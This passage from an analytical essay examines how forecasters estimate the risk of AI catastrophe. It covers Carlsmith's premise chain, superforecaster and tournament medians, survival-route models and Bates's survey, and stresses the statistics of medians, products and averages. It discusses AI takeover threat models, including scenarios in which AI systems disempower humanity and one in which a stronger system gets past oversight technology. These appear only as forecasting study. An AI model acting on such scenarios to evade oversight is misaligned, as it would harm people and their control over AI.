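In 2022 the group's overall estimate was about a third of the product of its median estimates for the premises, and in 2023 it was almost five times the product. Nobody in the group held the full set of medians as their own views, so these mismatches don't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, or that the superforecasters thought their premises were too alarming in 2022 and too reassuring in 2023.

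Two invented groups show how this happens. Each consists of three forecasters who judge two premises and then multiply correctly.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Product of the medians | Median of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 9% |
| Second group | 90% × 20% = 18% | 20% × 90% = 18% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 18% |

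In the first group, A and B each think a different premise is very unlikely. C thinks both are moderately likely and gives the median estimate for each, so the product of the medians is the same as C's estimate of the risk, 25%. Most of the group thinks the risk is 9%, which is 0.36 times that product.

In the second group, A and B again disagree about which premise is doubtful, and C thinks both are unlikely. C gives each premise 10%, so the median for each is the lower of A's and B's figures. The medians multiply to 4%, but two of the three forecasters put the risk at 18%, which is 4.5 times as high. The gaps in the two groups are close to the real ones for 2022 and 2023, even though every forecaster in the example is coherent.

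If an odd number of forecasters rank in the same order on every premise, from lowest probability to highest, multiplying the median probabilities gives the median of their products. Their products follow the same order, so the middle forecaster has both the median probability for each premise and the median product. A mismatch can arise only when some forecasters give a higher probability than others to one premise and a lower probability to another.

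In the 2022 data, nine of the 18 forecasters with complete rows gave at least one premise 5% or less, which was enough to make their whole product small. Non-expert 2 gave a figure that low to Timelines, Expert 6 to High-impact failures, and Non-expert 5 to Disempowerment. The spreadsheet's medians don't show this, because no premise has a median below 13.5%. The real group therefore resembles the first invented one, with several sceptics who have different reasons for doubt.

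The spreadsheet's medians also include answers from the three incomplete rows, but those rows don't cause the discrepancy. Without them, the premise medians multiply to 1.3%, which is even further from the typical forecaster's view.

### Five summaries of the same answers

A writer who wants one number for the 2022 round has several defensible choices, and they vary more than tenfold.

| Summary of the 2022 answers | Risk |
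|---|---|
| Median of the 18 products | 0.2% |
| Median of the 18 stated bottom lines | 0.3% |
| Product of the spreadsheet's six medians | 0.9% |
| Average of the 18 products | 1.6% |
| Average of the 18 stated bottom lines | 2.6% |

Both averages are much higher than the medians because a few people gave large numbers. The three highest bottom lines (15%, 12% and 7.7%) account for almost three quarters of the 2.6% average. A median does not depend on how far above the middle these answers are, so a single careless response has little effect on it. But the median can also be near zero in a group where one person in ten expects certain doom.

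The average is the appropriate figure for a reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, because it is the overall probability that this belief implies. But such a reader has reason to examine Experts 4 and 9 first, because their stated figures are so far above their products that they account for the whole difference between 1.6% and 2.6%.

The geometric mean avoids the mismatch between premises and products. To calculate it, one multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. The geometric means of the premises always multiply to the geometric mean of the products, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the first invented group, both calculations give 12.7%. However, a single estimate very close to zero greatly lowers the geometric mean. Expert 2's 0% would make the group's result 0%, and even without Expert 2, the other 17 products have a geometric mean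 of only 0.07%.

### What changed by 2023

Between the two rounds, the forecasters' median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of their median probabilities for the premises fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. The medians for the first three premises rose. The product fell because of the last three, especially Disempowerment, which went from 13.5% to 5%, and Catastrophe, which went from 76.5% to 40%.

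Hardly anyone in the first round gave Catastrophe a probability near 40%. Only two forecasters were between 20% and 75%, and both said 50%. When forecasts form two clusters like this, adding a few people to one side can move the median a long way. The forecasters who joined after the first round could therefore have caused the drop even if none of the original 21 had changed their minds.

The spreadsheet gives only the group medians for 2023, so the gap of 4.8 has more than one possible explanation. Everybody may have multiplied correctly, as in the second invented group. Some forecasters may instead have thought about the multiple-stage fallacy, which the survey described, and raised their overall estimates without changing their answers on the premises. Team discussion might also have exposed answers like Expert 4's and led people to correct one number but not the others.

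The ambiguous last premise doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. The first five medians from 2023 multiply to 0.5%, which implies a chance of any permanent disempowerment about half the stated 1% risk of catastrophe. These figures would be contradictory if they came from a single forecaster, but they aren't as medians of a group's answers.

The individual premises show more clearly than the totals where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. Their 2023 medians for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they were more inclined than he was to expect a world with powerful AI, good reasons to deploy it and a hard alignment problem. Their medians for the remaining three premises multiply to 0.5%, while his estimates multiply to 24.7%, almost fifty times as much.

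The superforecasters' median for Disempowerment was 5%, so if misaligned AI systems do cause a trillion dollars of damage, the typical superforecaster gives humanity a 95% chance of keeping or regaining control. Soares had argued to Carlsmith that very few systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everybody. The superforecasters seem to have believed nearly the opposite, unless many of them answered without fully imagining that the damage had already happened.

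Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. The arguments in their written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their forecasts on questions that reach decades ahead, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he does. But he accepted that he had to adjust somewhat, because if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less so.

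He also suspected that superforecasters' biggest advantage may be in weighing considerations, a skill that doesn't always show in their written arguments. If he is right, finding the reviews unpersuasive is a weaker reason to ignore the numbers than it seems.

### A shorter chain that runs to 2200

Two of the project's additional questions form a two-step chain for comparison. In May 2023 the median probability that AGI would exist by 2070 was 40%. Assuming that it did, the median probability that losing control of AGI would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future potential by 2200 was 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%.

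This is more than twice the stated 1% and almost twelve times the 0.2% from the six medians. The difference doesn't show that longer chains give lower answers, because the two chains describe different events. Carlsmith's premises have to come true by 2070, whereas the shorter chain allows another 130 years for the catastrophe.

In 1,000 futures that fit the shorter chain, AGI exists by 2070 in 400, and humanity loses control of it with catastrophic results in 24 of those. If 10 of the 24 catastrophes happen by 2070 and the other 14 later, the shorter chain matches the superforecasters' 1%. To match the 0.2%, only two of the 24 could happen by 2070. Neither split is absurd, because the group gave AGI only a 12% chance of existing by 2043. In most of the futures where AGI exists by 2070, it would therefore have existed for less than 27 years.

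The definitions differ too. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice the chance they gave AGI. Carlsmith accepts that the different definitions make the two figures compatible, but he questions whether they justify such a large gap. "Loss of control" could also cover catastrophes that don't satisfy all six of his premises, such as one that begins with an accidental deployment.

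The 2.4% is a product of medians, so it may differ from what the typical forecaster believed about the two steps together. In the invented groups, the same calculation, also with only two steps, was wrong by a factor of three or four.

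## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk from AI without working through a set of premises. Good Judgment's forecasters, a different group, first judged Carlsmith's premises the same year. The tournament also included experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change.

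The organisers asked each participant for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe and the probability that it would cause human extinction, but not for the probability of extinction if a catastrophe happened. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, confirms that the tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. Readers therefore cannot multiply a participant's answers and compare the product with that person's overall judgment. They can still calculate the conditional probabilities that the answers imply, and a survey held after the tournament included some conditional questions.

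### How it worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the tournament. (Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters.) They took part from June to October, in four stages that Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the last each team looked at what the other teams had said. Participants also wrote explanations, and the organisers paid prizes for those that teammates found most useful.

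Accuracy is hard to reward when the outcome is almost eighty years away, so for the long-run questions the Institute paid people for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar counts such payments among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys. But according to Karger, the report focuses on participants' own beliefs, which they gave in a separate, unpaid answer.

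The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Karger (2023) reported the full results in *Forecasting existential risks*. In a later journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side. However, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger puts little weight on these declines, since many other things were changing at the time.

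### From catastrophe to extinction

A population of 8 billion can't fall below 5,000 by 2100 without losing far more than 10% in some five-year period. Any AI extinction in that time is therefore also an AI catastrophe, and

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Dividing the published medians gives the last factor.

| Cause, group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction |
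|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| AI, superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI, superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI, experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI, experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters, 2100 | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

These are ratios of group medians, so they may differ from what the typical participant believed. They also can't show whether multiplying gives low answers, because the two factors must multiply to the stated total.

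The implied figures look partly reasonable, because an AI system that killed 800 million people before 2030 would probably be much less capable than one that did so in the 2090s, and so less likely to kill everyone else. The superforecasters also treated an AI catastrophe as about ten times more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, which makes sense if an AI system might keep pursuing the survivors, whereas a nuclear war stops when the weapons run out.

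The 18% is harder to reconcile with the arguments that Hadshar collected from the teams. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Others couldn't see why an AI system would put effort into hunting such people down. Someone fully convinced by this would probably put the chance of extinction after a catastrophe well below one in five. Either most superforecasters found the argument only partly convincing, or they estimated the two totals separately and never looked at the ratio.

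Splitting the totals also shows that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times as high, but their implied probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction is only 1.4 times as high.

The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of catastrophe at 1.82%, almost the same as superforecasters overall, but put the chance of extinction at only 0.088%. Together, these figures imply a 5% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. This estimate is rough because the subgroup had only 16 people.

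### Adding up the causes

The organisers also asked separately about extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Comparing these with the risks from particular causes checks the forecasts for consistency, but it doesn't test how forecasters handle a chain of conditional probabilities. Any one cause is enough for extinction, so one adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and a forecaster who conditions badly on earlier steps could still pass the check.

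If the causes cover every possibility and can't overlap, their probabilities should add up to the total. Overlap makes the total lower than the sum, and missing causes can make it higher. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
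| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Total, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |
| Total divided by sum | 1.1 | 2.1 |

For catastrophe, the risks from the listed causes add up to roughly the total risk. For extinction, they add up to less than half of the total. Overlap between causes can't explain this gap, because a nuclear war started by an AI system would be counted twice and make the sum too high. Costello and Watts's noise model doesn't explain it either, because noise should inflate the sum of the parts, not the total.

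The superforecasters may have been thinking of technologies not yet invented, or of climate change, which isn't on the list. The discrepancy may also arise because medians don't have to add up, just as they don't have to multiply. The pathogen figures also come from the survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing pathogens would spread dangerous information. And people may choose 1% because it is a round number that stands for "small".

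The experts' figures for AI (3%), nuclear weapons (0.55%) and other natural causes (0.004%) add up to about 3.6%, which leaves roughly 2.4 percentage points of their 6% for pathogens and everything else. This comparison is even looser because each of the three figures comes from specialists in that subject, while the 6% comes from all the experts together.

### What participants said about a world with AGI

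Most participants answered the later survey, which asked for the probability of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. The median superforecaster said 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts said 6% and 7%. The same superforecasters had earlier put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the same experts had put it at 2%. Hadshar therefore concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if AGI arrives by 2070.

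Hadshar's conclusion depends on how respondents read the question, which asked about human extinction without limiting it to extinction caused by AI. Anyone who took this literally would have included every other cause, so their answer should be compared with total extinction risk. In the tournament as a whole, that was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the conditional answers. On a literal reading, then, respondents thought the arrival of AGI would hardly change the risk of extinction. It seems more likely that people who had just been told to imagine AGI answered about AI, in which case Hadshar is right.

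If so, the answers give the probability of the second step in a two-step chain, and answers to other questions in the tournament give the probability of the first. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and experts by 2046. If those are the years by which each group thought advanced AI had a 50% chance of arriving, both gave it a more than 50% chance of arriving by 2070. The survey also included a question about "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance of such growth before 2100, and experts gave 25%.

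| Group and first step | First step by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given the first step | Product | Stated AI extinction risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | over 50% | 1% | over 0.5% | 0.225% | below 0.45 |
| Experts, AGI | over 50% | 6% | over 3% | 2% | below 0.67 |
| Superforecasters, 15% growth | at most 3% | 1% | at most 0.03% | 0.225% | at least 7.5 |
| Experts, 15% growth | at most 25% | 3% | at most 0.75% | 2% | at least 2.7 |

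The same overall judgment is less than half of one product and more than seven times another. AI could kill everybody without an economic boom beforehand, so the large gaps in the growth rows aren't a problem. Those rows only show how much of the risk a chain can leave out if its first step isn't necessary.

In the AGI rows, the overall judgment is lower than the product, which can't happen if the judgments are coherent. Different definitions of AGI may explain this. In the survey, AGI had to replace human labour cheaply and completely, or transform the economy to a comparable degree, while the date question used a list of capabilities that might arrive sooner. But even with the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave to AGI by 2070, the product would be 0.4%, still well above the overall judgment of 0.225%.

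When Carlsmith imagined seeing the systems he had described, he similarly expected to be more afraid than his numbers implied. If the same thing happened here, thinking in stages raised people's estimates, the opposite of the effect Yudkowsky described. But the medians aren't enough to establish this, and the order of the questions may also have mattered, because the survey came after months of argument about AI.

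### The 14% credited to Carlsmith

In a table of other people's forecasts, Hadshar lists "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%" beside the tournament's catastrophe figures of 2.13% and 12%. As a footnote in Hadshar's post explains, the 14% is the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gave his first four premises, the last of which is that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He never estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, which is what the tournament's figures measure, so his 14% doesn't show that he agreed with the experts' 12%.

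A financial crash could do a trillion dollars of damage without killing anyone. Killing 800 million people would certainly do more damage than that, so Carlsmith's 14% for high-impact failures is the most his chain allows for such a catastrophe. His numbers don't set a minimum. If half of his high-impact failures killed a tenth of humanity, the figure would be about 7%, and if one in ten did, it would be 1.4%, which is lower than the superforecasters' estimate. Two other differences lower his figure relative to theirs: his chain stops at 2070, and it leaves out deaths from AI that isn't seeking power, such as those in a nuclear war that starts because an army relied on bad software.

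Estimates from Good Judgment's superforecasters show how much the choice of event matters. Their 2022 medians for the same four premises multiply to 8.6%, four times the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave to mass death by a deadline thirty years later. The calculation is rough, but the two groups were answering different questions and probably didn't disagree that much about AI.

The two groups also allow a better comparison, because both consisted of superforecasters who answered in 2022 but only one was given a chain of six premises. That group's median product for existential catastrophe by 2070 was 0.2%. The other group's median for extinction was 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, and linear interpolation gives about 0.17% by 2070. The same method gives about 1.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2070.

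Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so the first group's estimate should be somewhat higher than 0.17%, and it is. If using the six premises had made estimates ten times too low, the corrected figure would be 2%, and superforecasters would have to consider permanent disempowerment more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Some people think that, but it would be surprising in a group so doubtful about AI takeover. An error of a factor of two or three could easily go undetected in such a loose comparison.

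### Hasty answers and borrowed numbers

Several participants were unimpressed. One estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and thought it was barely better than ordinary internet arguments. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. This is the same kind of mistake as calling a combination likelier than one of its parts, and it suggests that some individual answers would fail even the simplest consistency check. A third participant disagreed and thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

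In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant reported spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that they forgot their own reasoning. The comments also describe teammates as mostly a dozen anonymous usernames whose notes looked rushed. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

Karger accepted much of this. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He agreed that the dropouts were a big problem for measuring whether people had changed their minds, but he doubted that they distorted the final figures much, since those who stayed had hardly changed their forecasts. He also called the experts a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism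 meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. He pointed out that critics can always say participants should have spent more time.

The Institute tested that last complaint by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Over about eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 30. The groups initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and 25%, and their estimates barely converged. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with probabilities of 90% and 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics gave it about a 0.1% chance of leading to one by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 28%, so nearly all of their disagreement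 was about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe.

Shallow discussion makes the tournament's forecasts less reliable, but numbers borrowed from earlier estimates are a bigger problem for comparing the products of multiplied premises with overall judgments. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence. The organisers had included estimates by Ord and Carlsmith in the background material, and a participant who had put the probability of AI extinction at 22% suspected that many others treated these as the most pessimistic position a sensible person could take. One critic counted seven earlier forecasts in that material, four of which were 5%.

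Another participant thought that about an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. If so, some of the tournament's apparent overall judgments were calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Other participants may have started from Carlsmith's 5% and adjusted it slightly. Any bias in his method could then have affected the overall judgments too, making the two kinds of estimate agree more closely than they would if they were independent.

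In an experiment on members of the public, the way a question was presented strongly affected the answers. Participants first gave median estimates of 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The organisers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, many of them low, and the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. When a later version left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

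The estimates for AI thus fell by a factor of 600,000, but AI's share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%. In both sets of answers, the estimate for AI was smaller than the total, as consistency requires. People can keep their probabilities in sensible proportion to each other while having almost no idea how large any of them should be.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic agreed but said that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. The Institute had not repeated the experiment on either group by the time of Karger's 2024 interview.

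### Accuracy so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and concludes that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The tournament had 172 questions in total, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The resolved questions concern subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks.

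Both groups underestimated some of the progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This result alone would justify moving from equal trust in the two groups to almost four to one in favour of the experts. But it is one of the more surprising of 38 results, and the overall record favours neither group.

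These results can't show whether anyone's probabilities were coherent. A forecaster might do well on all 38 questions and still give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, and someone who multiplies correctly might still be wrong about the Olympiad. The results are more useful for revising individual premises. Someone who learns that they underestimated AI progress should raise their probability of AGI by 2070, and with it their estimate of extinction. If they raise the product and the overall judgment in the same proportion, the ratio between them doesn't change.

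Accurate short-run forecasts may not help us much in judging who is right about the long-run risk. Karger found that participants who disagreed about the danger from AI made surprisingly similar predictions for the next few years. Karger and colleagues also report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

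## Other staged estimates, including chains that end in survival

Carlsmith's chain lists what has to go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list ways for humanity to survive and multiply the chances that each one fails. They name four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
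- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is doomed only if all four routes fail. Each route's chance of failure is conditional on the earlier routes having failed, so the estimate again uses the chain rule. "Doom" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. It excludes futures in which AI systems rule but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

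One of the paper's invented forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives the four routes to survival a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working. Out of 1,000 futures, a technical plateau saves humanity in 100, and a ban saves it in 180 of the remaining 900. Alignment works in 360 of the 720 still left, and oversight works in 144 of the last 360. Humanity is destroyed in the other 216, so the chance of doom is 21.6%.

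The table compares the alignment fan with four of the paper's other invented forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a route works, given that the routes to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
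| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper makes two arithmetic slips. It gives a sixth forecaster, a "hesitant pessimist" who assigns each route between 5% and 25%, a doom estimate between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also says the strong optimist puts survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

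Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They base this on the four routes and give no separate overall judgment to compare it with.

The 5% is also quite sensitive to the inputs. If all four routes are equally likely to work, the probability of doom falls below 5% once each has about a 53% chance. At 60% each it is 2.6%, and at 70% it is 0.8%. Cappelen and colleagues point out that someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that either plateau works must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep doom under 5%. They consider this a demanding position for an optimist, but giving alignment and oversight a 50% chance each is enough to reach 75%. The case for 5% therefore rests on the paper's arguments against the individual routes, for example that a ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years while everybody had a reason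 to break it.

One route can also make another less likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Anyone estimating the chance of a ban has to estimate how many frightening accidents will happen first, and good oversight of early systems reduces that number.

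### When the missing route is a way to survive

The philosopher Dung admires the method but doubts that the four routes are the only ones. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, many of them misaligned and some completely beyond anyone's control. None of them takes over, because the others would stop it. Similarly, he says, no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far because no individual is capable of it and large groups that might want to do it find it hard to coordinate.

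Cappelen and colleagues count such worlds as cases of oversight. Dung thinks this stretches the word, since nobody is detecting or disabling anything. More importantly, a category that logically includes a scenario doesn't help if the forecaster never thought of that scenario when estimating the category's probability. For the same reason, he rejects adding a fifth route called "everything else", since nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of futures they haven't imagined.

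Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is too low if his chain omits a way for catastrophe to happen, while an estimate based on the survival list is too high if the list omits a way to avoid catastrophe. For example, if a balance of power among AI systems would save humanity in a quarter of the alignment fan's 216 doomed futures, the chance of doom falls from 21.6% to 16.2%.

Dung concludes that chains of destruction give a lower bound and survival lists an upper bound, and that forecasters should use both. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, they can tell that at least one is wrong without waiting for the outcome. For example, a person who shares Carlsmith's later view that the risk by 2070 is above 10% can hardly accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% for the next few thousand years. The definitions of catastrophe differ a little, which could explain a small conflict between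 the estimates.

But the bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right, and poor conditioning pushes both kinds of estimate in the same direction. A forecaster might again be torn between two equally plausible views, with each of four survival routes failing with 80% probability on one view and 20% on the other. If the forecaster judges each route without considering that the earlier ones failed, each gets a 50% chance of failure, and the product is 6.25%. The correct figure is the average of 41% and 0.2%, or about 21%, more than three times the supposed upper bound. Even if a fifth route saved humanity in half of the remaining cases, the risk would still be about 10%.

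### Long lists of alternatives

Dung also suggests collecting several separate arguments for doom, such as misalignment and deliberate misuse, and adding up their probabilities. To avoid double counting, the probability for each new route assumes the earlier ones haven't happened. Three routes at 10% each then add 10, 9 and 8.1 percentage points, for a total of 27.1%.

He worries that such a sum will be too low because some routes will be missing. It can also be far too high, through the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the correct probability for each of the three routes was 2%, the total should have been 5.9%.

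The fallacy and its reverse can describe the same calculation. The survival list is also a chain of conditions for doom, because doom requires every way of surviving to fail. A person who thinks of ten ways to survive and gives each a 50% chance arrives at about a 0.1% chance of doom. One critic could say that this person multiplied too many middling probabilities, and another that they were too generous to a long list of alternatives.

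### Bates's survey

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by the health economist Alex Bates, puts other people's answers into a version of Carlsmith's chain. Bates entered it in a contest held by the FTX Future Fund. The fund had estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI is developed by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential. It offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%.

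Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that somebody had invented AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. They separated an AGI that is out of control from one that obeys a person who wants to do harm. Bates also asked directly for the overall probability, so here the multiplied estimate can be compared with an overall judgment.

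| Step, given the steps above | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
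| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Gap | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The direct answer is slightly higher in both columns. Routes outside the chain could account for the whole difference, since the direct question covered any catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI. Those routes would have to make up 19% of the risk for the whole group and 24% for the experts, well below the half that Carlsmith allowed. Bates took the closeness of the two figures as a sign that people had answered consistently.

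That is a reasonable reading, but a comparison of group averages can't establish it, because some respondents may have been far too high and others far too low. The questions also had problems. People understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that no other disaster would happen first, which Bates thought had made the answers slightly too high.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, rather than either of these totals. It comes from a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the six answers, and repeats the process 5,000 times. One simulated chain might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people can contain a rogue system.

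About half of these chains gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The distribution is lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product small, and even a later answer of 100% can't raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and that people overestimate the danger because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

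The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated products. Their arithmetic mean is about 9.6%. Bates later also multiplied each respondent's own answers together, so there are four figures in all.

| What gets multiplied | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The drop from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from mixing answers from different respondents and from choosing a different average. The underlying answers are the same, and multiplying doesn't explain the drop because all four figures are based on products.

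The percentages in the survey table probably aren't ordinary averages. If they were, the simulation should have averaged about 18.7%, not 9.6%, because when every step is drawn independently at random, the average of the products should equal the product of the averages. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% in order to convert them into odds, and averaging on the scale of odds gives extreme answers more influence. If Bates combined the direct answers in the same way, the gaps of 1.2 and 1.3 come from comparing figures averaged by the same method, but even perfectly coherent respondents could produce gaps of that size.

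### Insurance on a badly wired house

Much of the discussion under *'Dissolving' AI Risk* concerned the choice of average. One critic pointed out that Bates's results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The critic argued more generally that a probability of a probability can be reduced to a single probability. If there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that the figure is 45%, the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

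Bates answered that the shape of the distribution matters more than any single number, and used a house as an example. Homes in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A homeowner there learns that a bad electrician, Smith, wired some of them. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of catching fire, and any other house has a 1% chance. The owner should find out whether Smith wired their house, because the two cases call for different precautions.

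This is good advice, but the example supports the critic on the number. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses, which makes the geometric mean of the risks about 2%. But 10% of the houses burn down every year, so an owner who doesn't know who did the wiring faces a 10% chance of a fire, and an insurer who based premiums on 2% would soon go bankrupt.

Bates stated only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The argument for it is stronger when a reader wants to combine the opinions of forecasters who have seen different parts of the evidence, but combining opinions this way doesn't show that most possible worlds are safe. Another commenter asked what the simulated worlds were supposed to represent. Suppose a quarter of respondents say that alignment is almost certainly easy and the rest say it is almost certainly hard. This could mean that the difficulty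 of alignment is a fact of nature that nobody can change. It could also mean that alignment will be easy if careful, well-funded developers are the only ones with AGI, which people could try to bring about.

### Chains that nobody believes

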